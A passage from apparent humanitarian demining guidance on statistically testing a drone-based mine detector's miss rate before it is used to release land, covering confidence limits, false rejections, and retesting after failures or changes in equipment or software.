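The last response follows UNMAS's recommendation to reclassify the land as a confirmed hazardous area, investigate why the organisation released it and change the policy if necessary.

During a suspension, the operator can still use the detector to find mines, because a confirmed mark shows where a mine is even if the detector misses 30% of the others. This use can continue until a check shows that the detector has become too poor to help. The operator should use it to release land only after a check has shown that its miss rate is within the allowed maximum. If that maximum is 5% and the check uses 100 targets, the detector can miss at most one. One miss puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate at 4.7%, and two misses put it at 6.2%.

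A result of between two and nine misses does not establish whether the detector is within its budget. The stricter test will also reject some good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 2% would pass only 40% of the time. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) notes more generally that when data are scarce, a wide upper limit can trigger a fallback even though the risk is acceptable. For land that people will farm, these false rejections are worth accepting, and testing on more targets makes them less common.

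Before returning a suspended detector to use, the operator should test it on new targets in the condition where it failed. The test can't include targets used to choose the new threshold or retrain the model, because the detector may do better on those than on others. If the detector fails again, the operator should find and correct the cause before retesting, rather than repeat the test until it passes. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 5% has about a 4% chance of passing the 100-target test on one attempt, but a 31% chance of passing at least once in ten.

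The survey team should repeat the same test after any change of drone, camera, flying height or software. If the detector is an online service, the supplier could change it without the team noticing, so the contract should require the supplier to notify the team of each new version and let the team keep the old one until it has tested the replacement.
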